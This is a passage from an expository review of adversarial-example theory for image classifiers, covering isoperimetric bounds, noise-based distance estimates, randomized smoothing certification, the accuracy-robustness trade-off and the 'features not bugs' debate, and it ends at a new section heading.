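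On the 500-dimensional sphere, starting from an error rate of 1%, each step takes a distance of about 0.13, so an adversary with a budget of 0.26 can turn 99% of inputs into errors. The exact calculation with caps gives a budget of 0.21. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that the general method is less precise because it never uses the best shape.

Their sharper results are for "normal Lévy families", spaces in which α(b) is at most k₁e^(−k₂b²n) for constants k₁ and k₂. When typical distances in such a space are about 1, nearly all inputs are within a distance of order 1/√n of an error, at any fixed error rate. These families include spheres, Gaussian distributions, the solid cube and ball with evenly spread data, and the set of all orderings of n objects.

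The result also applies to every distribution with independent coordinates, if distance means the number of coordinates changed. If a classifier has 1% test error on inputs with 3,072 independent coordinates, an adversary who may change any 170 or so of them can turn at least 99% of inputs into errors, by the inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use. The example doesn't apply directly to CIFAR-10, because the pixels of a photograph are far from independent.

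Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, starts from another condition, which each class must satisfy. The condition limits how far, on average, probability must move to turn the class's distribution into another one, given how much the two differ. The limit depends on a parameter σ, which Dohmatob calls the natural noise level. Gaussian distributions satisfy the condition, as do the uniform distribution on a sphere and smooth transformations of either. If a classifier has error rate μ on such a class, the average distance from a point in the class to the nearest error is at most σ(√(2 ln(1/μ)) + √(π/2)).

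For the inner sphere at 1% error, this bound is 0.19, nearly twice the distance to the best cap. For a class with independent Gaussian noise of size σ in each of 3,072 coordinates, the bound is about 4.3σ, while a typical member is about 55σ from the class average. The bound for such a class doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so as dimensions are added, errors get closer relative to a typical member's distance from the average.

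All of these proofs need an error rate above zero. As μ shrinks to zero, the logarithm grows without limit and the ceiling disappears.

### Limits on perfect classifiers

On the two spheres, a classifier makes no errors if it calls an input "inner" when it is within 1.15 of the centre and "outer" otherwise. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point out that an adversary with a budget of 0.15 can't fool this classifier on any input. High-dimensional spheres therefore don't make vulnerability inevitable, so they state the limit from the isoperimetric inequality only for classifiers with at least some given error rate.

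They also prove a limit that applies to every classifier. Suppose two inputs from different classes are less than 2ε apart. The point halfway between them is within ε of both, so any label it gets will be wrong for one of them. The lowest possible error under attacks of size ε is therefore the share of the data one would have to delete to leave the classes 2ε apart. For the spheres, this error is zero when ε is below 0.15 and then jumps to one half, because separating the classes that far would require deleting one of them entirely. The limit depends on how close the classes are, regardless of test error.

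Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, distinguishes between theorems that derive vulnerability from ordinary test error and theorems that constrain all classifiers. Dohmatob puts *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) in the first group, but that paper's main results do not assume any particular error rate.

Shafahi and colleagues study data in the cube of possible pictures. They require that the classifier give some class's label to no more than half of the cube. The other labels then fill at least half, and by an isoperimetric inequality for the cube nearly every point is close to that half. If U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere, compared with an even spread over the cube, then the share of its inputs that are misclassified or within L2 distance ε of another label is at least

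1 − U·e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For a class spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and this share is 99.97% at ε = 1, a short distance compared with the cube's diagonal in 3,072 dimensions. But the result depends heavily on U. If the class is spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of 0.81, U is about 10²⁸¹, and the formula guarantees nothing even at ε = 10. The theorem is also weak for L∞ distance. For an evenly spread class whose label covers half the cube, allowing the usual change of 8/255 per pixel raises the guaranteed share only from 50% to 53%.

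Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the adversary's strength and the measure of distance. They also note that a classifier could escape the theorem by answering "don't know" on most of the cube, although an adversary could then push images into that region.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that a generator produces the images. The generator turns a latent vector, a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution, into an image. The paper also assumes that the generator is smooth, meaning that moving the latent vector by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. If no label covers more than half of the images, at least 83% of them are within 2L of an image with a different label. When d is large and L is not, 2L is small compared with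 the size of a typical image.

Fawzi and colleagues use the prediction-change definition, and Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition. Both theorems therefore hold even for perfect classifiers, and neither shows that mistakes are close to typical inputs.

Fawzi and colleagues also give an example in which the boundary's shape affects robustness while the upper bound on robustness stays the same. Suppose two labels each cover half of a 100-dimensional latent space. If a single flat boundary separates them, only 0.8% of points are within 0.01 of the other label, the lowest share possible for any arrangement. If the labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, with cells one unit wide, the share is at least 63%.

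Their tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that networks trained on images may be far below the ceiling, unlike the networks on the spheres. Using a generator with 100 latent numbers, they calculated that at least a quarter of images must have an image with another label within 10% of a typical image's length (its L2 distance from an all-black picture). For an ordinary network, a quarter of the images had one within 0.02% of that length, and for an adversarially trained network, within 0.2%. The true ceiling may be lower than 10%, because the researchers estimated the generator's smoothness cautiously.

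Smoothness is also the assumption most open to doubt. A generator that uses a separate function for each class can jump between classes, and *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) derives limits for generators of that kind. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their theorem would also apply to human vision. If people are hard to fool with small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

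## The same view for images, from errors in random noise

Ford and colleagues extended the argument from spheres to photographs by considering noisy copies of a single photograph. They chose the random noise, so they knew the distribution of the copies, whereas the distribution of photographs in general is unknown. The argument then starts from the error rate on noisy pictures instead of the test error on ordinary ones, and the two can differ widely. One of their networks labelled about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 59% of those with shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in poor light.

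### From an error rate to a distance

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each coordinate, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose the boundary near a photograph is flat, so that the error set is a half-space at distance d. A noisy copy is wrong if the noise carries it more than d towards the boundary, and movement in any other direction makes no difference. The noise in that one direction also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. Solving for d gives

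d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23. That distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, n, but the noise typically moves the picture by σ√n. In three dimensions that is 0.17, less than the distance to the error. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, it is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the error. An adversary who spreads a change of 0.23 evenly over the picture shifts each coordinate by about one of the 256 brightness levels.

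Reducing the error rate in noise increases the distance to the nearest error very slowly. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with much stronger noise, at σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ before this distance exceeds 5.

### What holds for errors of any shape

Real boundaries aren't flat, so for a network the formula is only a prediction. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by Borell, holds for error sets of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, the share within distance ε of an error is at least

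Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

The share is exactly this when the error set is a half-space. For μ below one half, the median noisy copy is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error, the same distance as for a flat boundary. If 1% of noisy copies are errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of all copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47.

The inequality doesn't limit how far the clean photograph is from an error. Suppose a classifier is right on everything within 5.71 of the photograph and wrong on everything farther away. At σ = 0.1, the noise moves nearly every copy by almost the same distance, and only 1% of copies end up beyond 5.71. The typical noisy copy is 0.16 from an error, which satisfies the inequality, but the photograph is 5.71 from one, more than 24 times the flat-boundary prediction. Errors can also be much closer to the photograph than predicted, because a region of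 errors could reach almost to it and be so thin that practically no noisy copy lands there.

So for ordinary photographs, the link between noise and adversarial distance depends on the shape of the error set after all.

### The distances in trained networks

Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on clean pictures, one on noisy pictures and one on adversarial examples. They also tested two networks, trained with and without noise, on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test picture they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, that error would be at a distance of 2.33 times the noise level, and for most pictures the measured distance was close to this. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors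 farther away than predicted. PGD can overestimate distances, so some of that deviation could come from the search.

The agreement is weaker for some pictures. When the researchers added noise with σ = 0.08 to an ImageNet picture of a panda, the network labeled it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack aimed at any wrong label found an error at 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, the network would mislabel about 38% of the noisy copies. Either the network mislabeled noisy copies far more often than the 0.1% rate for "miniature poodle" suggests, or the boundary near the closest error isn't flat.

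Ford and colleagues also used PGD to attack 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture. In all five networks, the median distance to an error was close to the largest that the isoperimetric inequality allows. They conclude that adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network more robust around noisy pictures mainly by lowering its error rate in noise.

Noise training and adversarial training both increased the noise level a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. This is good evidence that the two quantities are linked, because each method also improved the quantity it didn't target.

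Training on noise doesn't remove the errors, though. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 was 99.9% accurate on its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% accurate on noisy test pictures. For about 40% of test pictures, another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies. The formula predicts an error within a distance of 0.31 from each of those pictures.

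Testing in noise can also reveal that a defence doesn't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only kept attacks from getting a useful gradient, without removing the nearby errors. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. This test doesn't use the gradient, so hiding the gradient doesn't help a defence pass.

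### Fog, contrast and handwritten digits

Ford and colleagues also used a benchmark with many types of image corruption, not just Gaussian noise, each at five levels of severity. The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over all severities except in the last two columns.

| Training | All corruptions | Impulse noise | Glass blur | Severest fog | Severest loss of contrast |
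|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 76.3% | 53.3% | 51.1% | 76.6% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 68.8% | 80.2% | 44.2% | 55.3% |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 38.0% | 19.4% |

Both kinds of training improved average accuracy but seriously reduced accuracy on fog and contrast. Training with stronger noise (σ = 0.4) lowered the average to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

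The formula assumes independent noise in every coordinate, while fog and low contrast change the whole picture in a coordinated way, so these results don't contradict it. But these results do count against the broader idea that resisting an adversary and coping with corrupted pictures are the same ability. Ford and colleagues call the relationship "more complicated" for corruptions other than noise.

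Accuracy on noisy images can also be very specific to the kind of noise. An ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on images with the most severe Gaussian noise in the benchmark. It was only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published copies of those images, which are stored as compressed JPEG files, although people can barely see the difference.

On MNIST, the link between adversarial robustness and accuracy in Gaussian noise does not hold. An adversarially trained network that resists small L∞ changes was 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When the noise instead turned random pixels black, the adversarially trained network was 27.5% accurate and the ordinary one 81.4%.

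Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to apply a threshold to each pixel, which works on MNIST because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. If the threshold is halfway, an adversary who can change each pixel by at most 0.4 can't push a purely black or white pixel across it, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of such pixels across. The boundary of such a network is far from flat, so its error rate in noise is a poor guide to its adversarial distance. Failing a noise test therefore doesn't prove that a defence is useless against small changes.

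### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used accuracy in noise to build a classifier with guaranteed robustness. Their method, randomised smoothing, makes a new classifier out of an existing one. To label a picture, it runs many noisy copies through the original classifier and returns the most common answer. If the original gives the same label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier gives that label to every picture within L2 distance

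σΦ⁻¹(p).

If the label is correct, p is 1 − μ, and the guaranteed radius equals the flat-boundary distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

To see why, suppose an adversary moves the picture by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the label stays the same as long as more than half of the new cloud still gets it. We know only that the original classifier gives other labels to a share 1 − p of the old cloud. These errors reduce the majority most if they fill a half-space on the side the picture is moving towards, because that is where the move raises the probability most. In that worst case, the share of copies with the right label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is still more than one half if r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

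A flat boundary is therefore the worst case for the smoothed classifier, although it is the best case in the isoperimetric inequality. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so the original classifier may still make errors right next to the picture.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified that 49% of test pictures were correctly labelled and would stay so under any change of L2 length up to 0.5. Certifying against larger changes requires stronger noise, which hides more of the picture. To certify 12% of pictures against changes of length up to 3, they had to raise the noise's standard deviation, σ, from 0.25 to 1, and the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% to 44%.

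Better accuracy in noise has since led to larger guarantees. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) before classifying it. They also trained the classifier on the cases where the cleaning misled it most. Of 100 sampled ImageNet pictures, they certified 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1. They used a newer classifier than Cohen and colleagues did, so the gain isn't due to the cleaning alone.

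The certificates take a lot of computation because they rely on sampling. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method needs up to 100,000 noisy copies per picture, and more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ with 99.9% confidence, because a finite sample can't prove that the error rate is zero. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces part of the sampling with an approximate calculation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster and raises certified accuracy.

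### Why large random changes mostly do no harm

Networks withstand random changes much larger than the adversarial ones that fool them, which may seem odd if errors in noise and adversarial examples are so closely linked. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, call this the "paradox of apparent stability". They trained networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart and found adversarial examples for about 90% of the correctly labelled test pictures. They tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable picture, scaled to a multiple of the length of the smallest adversarial change they had found.

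| Length of random changes, relative to the adversarial one | Vulnerable test pictures with at least one error in 2,000 tries |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 41% |

On ImageNet, random changes ten times as long caused errors on only 2.5% of vulnerable pictures with one standard network and 1.4% with another.

This doesn't conflict with the formula. With a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, random changes must be about 24 times as long as the adversarial one to cause errors 1% of the time. Sutton and colleagues themselves explain the paradox with a flat boundary. They prove that if the boundary is at distance d, a random change of length up to r crosses it with a probability of at most

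½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

If the boundary were flat, a random change with r = 10d in 3,072 dimensions would cause an error about once in ten million tries. With 2,000 tries per picture, at most one picture in 5,000 should show an error, but 41% did. The networks were therefore much more sensitive to random changes than they would be with a flat boundary at the measured distance.

Sutton and colleagues found an adversarial example for a picture of a cat at distance 1.94. Random changes of length 19.4 caused errors in 83 of 2,000 tries, and from that rate the formula predicts an error at about 0.61. For a picture of an aeroplane, they found one at 0.39, while the formula predicts one at about 0.20 from the error rate in noise. Their attack searched only along the gradient at the original picture, so it may well have missed closer errors. Curved boundaries could also explain why the predicted distances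 are shorter, if errors lie in many directions around the picture.

Sutton and colleagues object that methods such as randomised smoothing would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. That is true if the noise keeps a fixed length as dimensions are added, but smoothing fixes σ, the size of the noise in each coordinate, so the length grows with √n. With r = σ√n, the bound above approaches ½e^(−d²/2σ²), which doesn't depend on n. At σ = 0.25, the noise moves a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture by about 97 to certify a radius of around 0.5.

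More recent work shows the same contrast between typical and worst-case changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves for a linear regression problem that the error added by making a model withstand all but a small share of random changes shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, while the error added by making it withstand every change does not.

Random noise can fail to find an error either because errors are rare or because the noise is too small to reach a very large error region nearby. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) argues that adversarial errors must take up a very small volume, because otherwise a few random samples would find one. That doesn't follow, since a half-space of errors fills half of all space, and small random changes would still almost never find it.

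The two groups disagree about training on noise. Sutton and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy without making networks much less vulnerable. In one test, they added random values of up to 0.5 to every coordinate during training. Over nine pairs of classes, average test accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.6%, while the average distance to the errors they found rose for five pairs and fell for four. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement in robustness, and their evidence on distances is stronger because PGD searches more thoroughly for errors. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell less, from 75.9% to 74.2%, for their ImageNet network trained on noise with σ = 0.4.

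## The view that accuracy and robustness pull apart

Training on noise slightly lowered the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' networks on clean pictures, and adversarial training usually lowers it more. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 79.6%, compared with 92.2% for a standard network. The newest robust models have narrowed this gap, though *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds it substantial. Accuracy and robustness may also conflict in networks not trained for robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones could be fooled by smaller changes to a picture.

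On a third view, test error and vulnerability can move in opposite directions, whereas they should fall together if they were one problem. This is because a classifier may get its last few percentage points of accuracy from patterns that an adversary can easily reverse.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which accuracy and robustness must conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

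Suppose p is 0.95, d is 3,072 and η is 3/√d, or 0.054. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all 3,072 has a standard deviation of 0.018, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. Its sign therefore matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

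If an adversary can change every coordinate by up to 2η, or 0.108, it can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The strong feature would have to move by 1 to reach zero, so a classifier that uses it alone is still 95% accurate under attack.

No cleverer combination of the features avoids the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

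δp/(1 − p)

against an adversary with an L∞ budget of 2η or more. With p = 0.95, this is 19δ. A classifier with 96% accuracy therefore has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% accuracy has at most 19%. At 95% accuracy the limit is also 95%, which the strong feature achieves on its own.

The 19% comes from the 95% of inputs on which the strong feature is right. After the attack, their strong feature still points to the true label, but their weak features point to the opposite one. This makes them look exactly like unattacked inputs that have the opposite label and a wrong strong feature. Those unattacked inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 1% error gets at most a fifth of them wrong. It classifies an attacked input correctly only where it would misclassify the matching unattacked input, so it gets at most a fifth of the attacked inputs right, and a fifth of 95% is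 19%. More training data can't help, because the limit holds even for a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s. When they trained it only on the pixels that correlated best with the label, it was more robust than an adversarially trained one. As they added pixels that correlated less with the label, its accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

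### Room below the ceiling

This trade-off is compatible with the ceiling that test error sets on d(E), the average distance to the nearest error, for spheres. Lowering the test error raises the ceiling, but the model may still end up farther below it. In 500 dimensions, the ceiling is 0.10 at 1% error and 0.14 at 0.1% error. Suppose one classifier has 1% error, all in a single cap, and a d(E) of 0.10, while another has 0.1% error, scattered so that d(E) is 0.05. The second is more accurate and more vulnerable, and both are consistent with the theorem. Gilmer and colleagues' networks were so close to the ceiling that they had little room for such a trade-off, but Fawzi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks seemed to be far below theirs.

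The distance measure matters too. The ceilings for spheres and Gaussian data limit L2 distance, while the adversary in Tsipras and colleagues' task has an L∞ budget. Moving all 3,072 weak features by 0.108 is a change of L2 length 6, but turning the strong feature from +1 to −1 is a change of only 2. If the adversary had an L2 budget instead, the conflict between the averaging classifier and the strong-feature classifier would disappear. At a budget of 0.9, the averaging classifier would have 98% robust accuracy and the strong-feature classifier 95%. At 1.1, they would have 97% and zero.

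The theorem also relies on the corrupted-instance definition, which requires the classifier to give an attacked input its original label. In this task, the attack makes the opposite label more likely for over 99% of inputs. If the more likely label counted as correct, the best classifier would make no errors on any input. The example is therefore a good model of photographs only if photographs contain weak patterns that predict the label but that people ignore, so that people would say the label was still the same after an attack on those patterns.

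### Fragile patterns in photographs

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looked for such patterns. It defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For an input x with label y, either +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

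To test whether networks use non-robust features, the researchers made a training set in which almost every label looked wrong. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog slightly until an ordinary network labelled it "cat", then add it to the new training set with that label, though it still looked like a dog to a person. They did this for every picture in the original training set, trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

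| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same target for every picture in a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% in the last row is the most surprising result. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call the dogs in the test set cats and score close to zero. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. To do better than that, the network must have learned something about real cats from alterations that people could hardly see.

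This is evidence that at least some adversarial examples lie in consistent directions that reflect real differences between the classes, rather than at random points scattered around each picture. If they were random points peculiar to one network, the direction from a dog picture to the nearest point misclassified as "cat" would have nothing to do with cats, and a second network couldn't learn to recognise cats from it.

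This view would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, which Davis saw as a problem for the idea that they are accidents of training. Networks trained on similar data would learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered pictures, and those that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

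In another experiment they tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activity as the training picture in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures gave a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used a standard network to make the pictures, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Robustness therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

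None of this makes a trade-off inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues themselves give an example where ordinary training learns a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

### Criticisms of the experiment

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, and the researchers answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

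Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of robust features. With random targets, a dog picture is no more likely to be labelled "cat" than anything else, so even a slight shift towards a cat's visible features could teach a network something. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target pictures using only provably robust features, and it got 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so these features could account for a good part of the 63.3%. On the fixed-target pictures the same method got 6.8%, worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target set to deal with this concern, and Goh agreed that its result was better supported.

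*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training pictures. A new network, trained with these labels on only the 18,768 pictures that the first had got wrong, reached 49.7%. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the first network, so the new one partly copies it. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had this kind of copying in mind, because it can produce an accurate network only if the copied features are useful.

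The most informative comment was Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Nakkiran changed the attack to search for pictures that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. At a budget of 8/255, the attack still fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but the resulting pictures fooled a newly trained network in the same way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment, a network trained on the PGD pictures got 23.7% of ordinary test pictures right, while one trained on the new pictures got 2.5%.

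So some errors close to photographs have nothing to do with useful patterns. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this result also weakens Wallace's explanation. The labels in both of Nakkiran's training sets came from the original network's mistakes, so if such labels were enough to copy a network, both sets should have worked.

Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile patterns to learn. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixels run from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. But after a large network had fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training images, changes of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became vulnerable as it memorised the wrong labels, much as in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments.

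Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so fixing the bugs wouldn't be enough. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs". Both kinds can exist near the same photograph, and the search method affects which kind a researcher finds.

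### Classes that lie far apart

The main reply to Tsipras and colleagues is that real classes don't overlap as theirs do. Yang and colleagues measured the gaps between differently labelled pictures in three datasets besides CIFAR-10, again in L∞ distance. One of these datasets, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap from test to training set | Smaller gap divided by 2ε |
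|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The researchers had to leave out a handful of pictures, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels. In SVHN, for example, they removed three of 73,257.

If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that labels each input with the nearest class is perfectly accurate, and no change smaller than r can fool it. Nearest neighbour has safe zones around its training pictures for the same reason. Here every possible picture has a safe zone, because the classifier uses the distance to the whole class, including pictures nobody has collected.

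Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task overlap, and that the theorem applies only when ε is at least as large as the gap between the class averages in each weak coordinate.

But a sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' task, with 3,072 weak features, the closest pair with opposite labels would be about 3.8 apart in L∞ distance, because any two inputs almost always differ greatly in at least one coordinate. That is nearly eighteen times 2ε, a wider margin than in most of the real datasets. The sample would easily pass Yang and colleagues' test, yet no classifier for the task can have both 99% accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy.

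Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than whole distributions. People can still tell a dog from a cat after a change of eight brightness levels per coordinate, which is a better reason to expect real classes to be separated. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

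### A robust classifier may be hard to learn

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, it may be too complex for the models in use. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives an example where each coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With 13,500 coordinates, the sign of their sum is right about 99% of the time. The sum is typically about 270 on the correct side of zero, but an adversary who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can move the sum by 6,750. Every linear classifier for this task is vulnerable. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them removes the adversary's changes, so a slightly more complex classifier is both accurate and robust.

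The difference in complexity can be much larger. In another of Nakkiran's examples, the label is the answer to a problem that takes exponential time to solve, and one coordinate encodes that answer as a tiny signal. An ordinary classifier can read the signal, but an adversary can erase it, so a robust classifier has to solve the problem.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies separated classes. For N training examples in d dimensions, a network with roughly N × d weights can correctly classify every training example and everything close to it. But for some distributions, the network size needed for low robust error on new inputs grows exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes. If the data lies on a surface with only k dimensions, the required size grows exponentially with k. These are worst cases, and photographs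 may not need such large networks.

Having too little data is also a problem. Yang and colleagues found that models trained with robust methods did much better on training images than on new ones, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) stresses how much the amount of training data matters.

### Recent theory on whether the trade-off is inherent

Theorists have found that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for some distributions and small under certain conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, claims only that the trade-off occurs for some distributions. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in its setting, adversarial training reduces standard accuracy even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

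In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the boundary of the most accurate classifier with the boundary that is best against an adversary with budget ε. They assume that the classifier can take any shape and that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other as one moves away from the first boundary. The two boundaries are then at most a constant times ε apart if the first is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners.

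Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. The two results are still compatible, because Morris and colleagues show what happens as ε shrinks while the distribution stays the same, and Tsipras and colleagues' theorem applies only when ε is at least 2η. Morris and colleagues' result is also of little use for understanding learning from a realistic number of pictures, since its guarantee for finite data would need more than 10^6,900 examples with ε = 0.031 and 3,072 dimensions.

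Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, ask how much extra computation robustness requires when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. They consider classifiers for which at most a share Kr of inputs lie within L2 distance r of the boundary, for every r. For a single flat boundary through the centre, K is about 0.8. An older method finds a classifier nearly as accurate as the best of these, but it may leave a large share of inputs very close to the boundary. The new algorithm keeps the share within distance r to at most a constant times Kr. It takes nearly the same time as learning without robustness if Kr is no larger than about the accuracy one is willing to lose.

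So in this setting, requiring robustness makes it only slightly harder to match the best robust classifier. But a classifier with a more intricate boundary could be more accurate than any robust one, and the algorithm can't recover that extra accuracy.

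## Whether real images have the geometry the proofs assume

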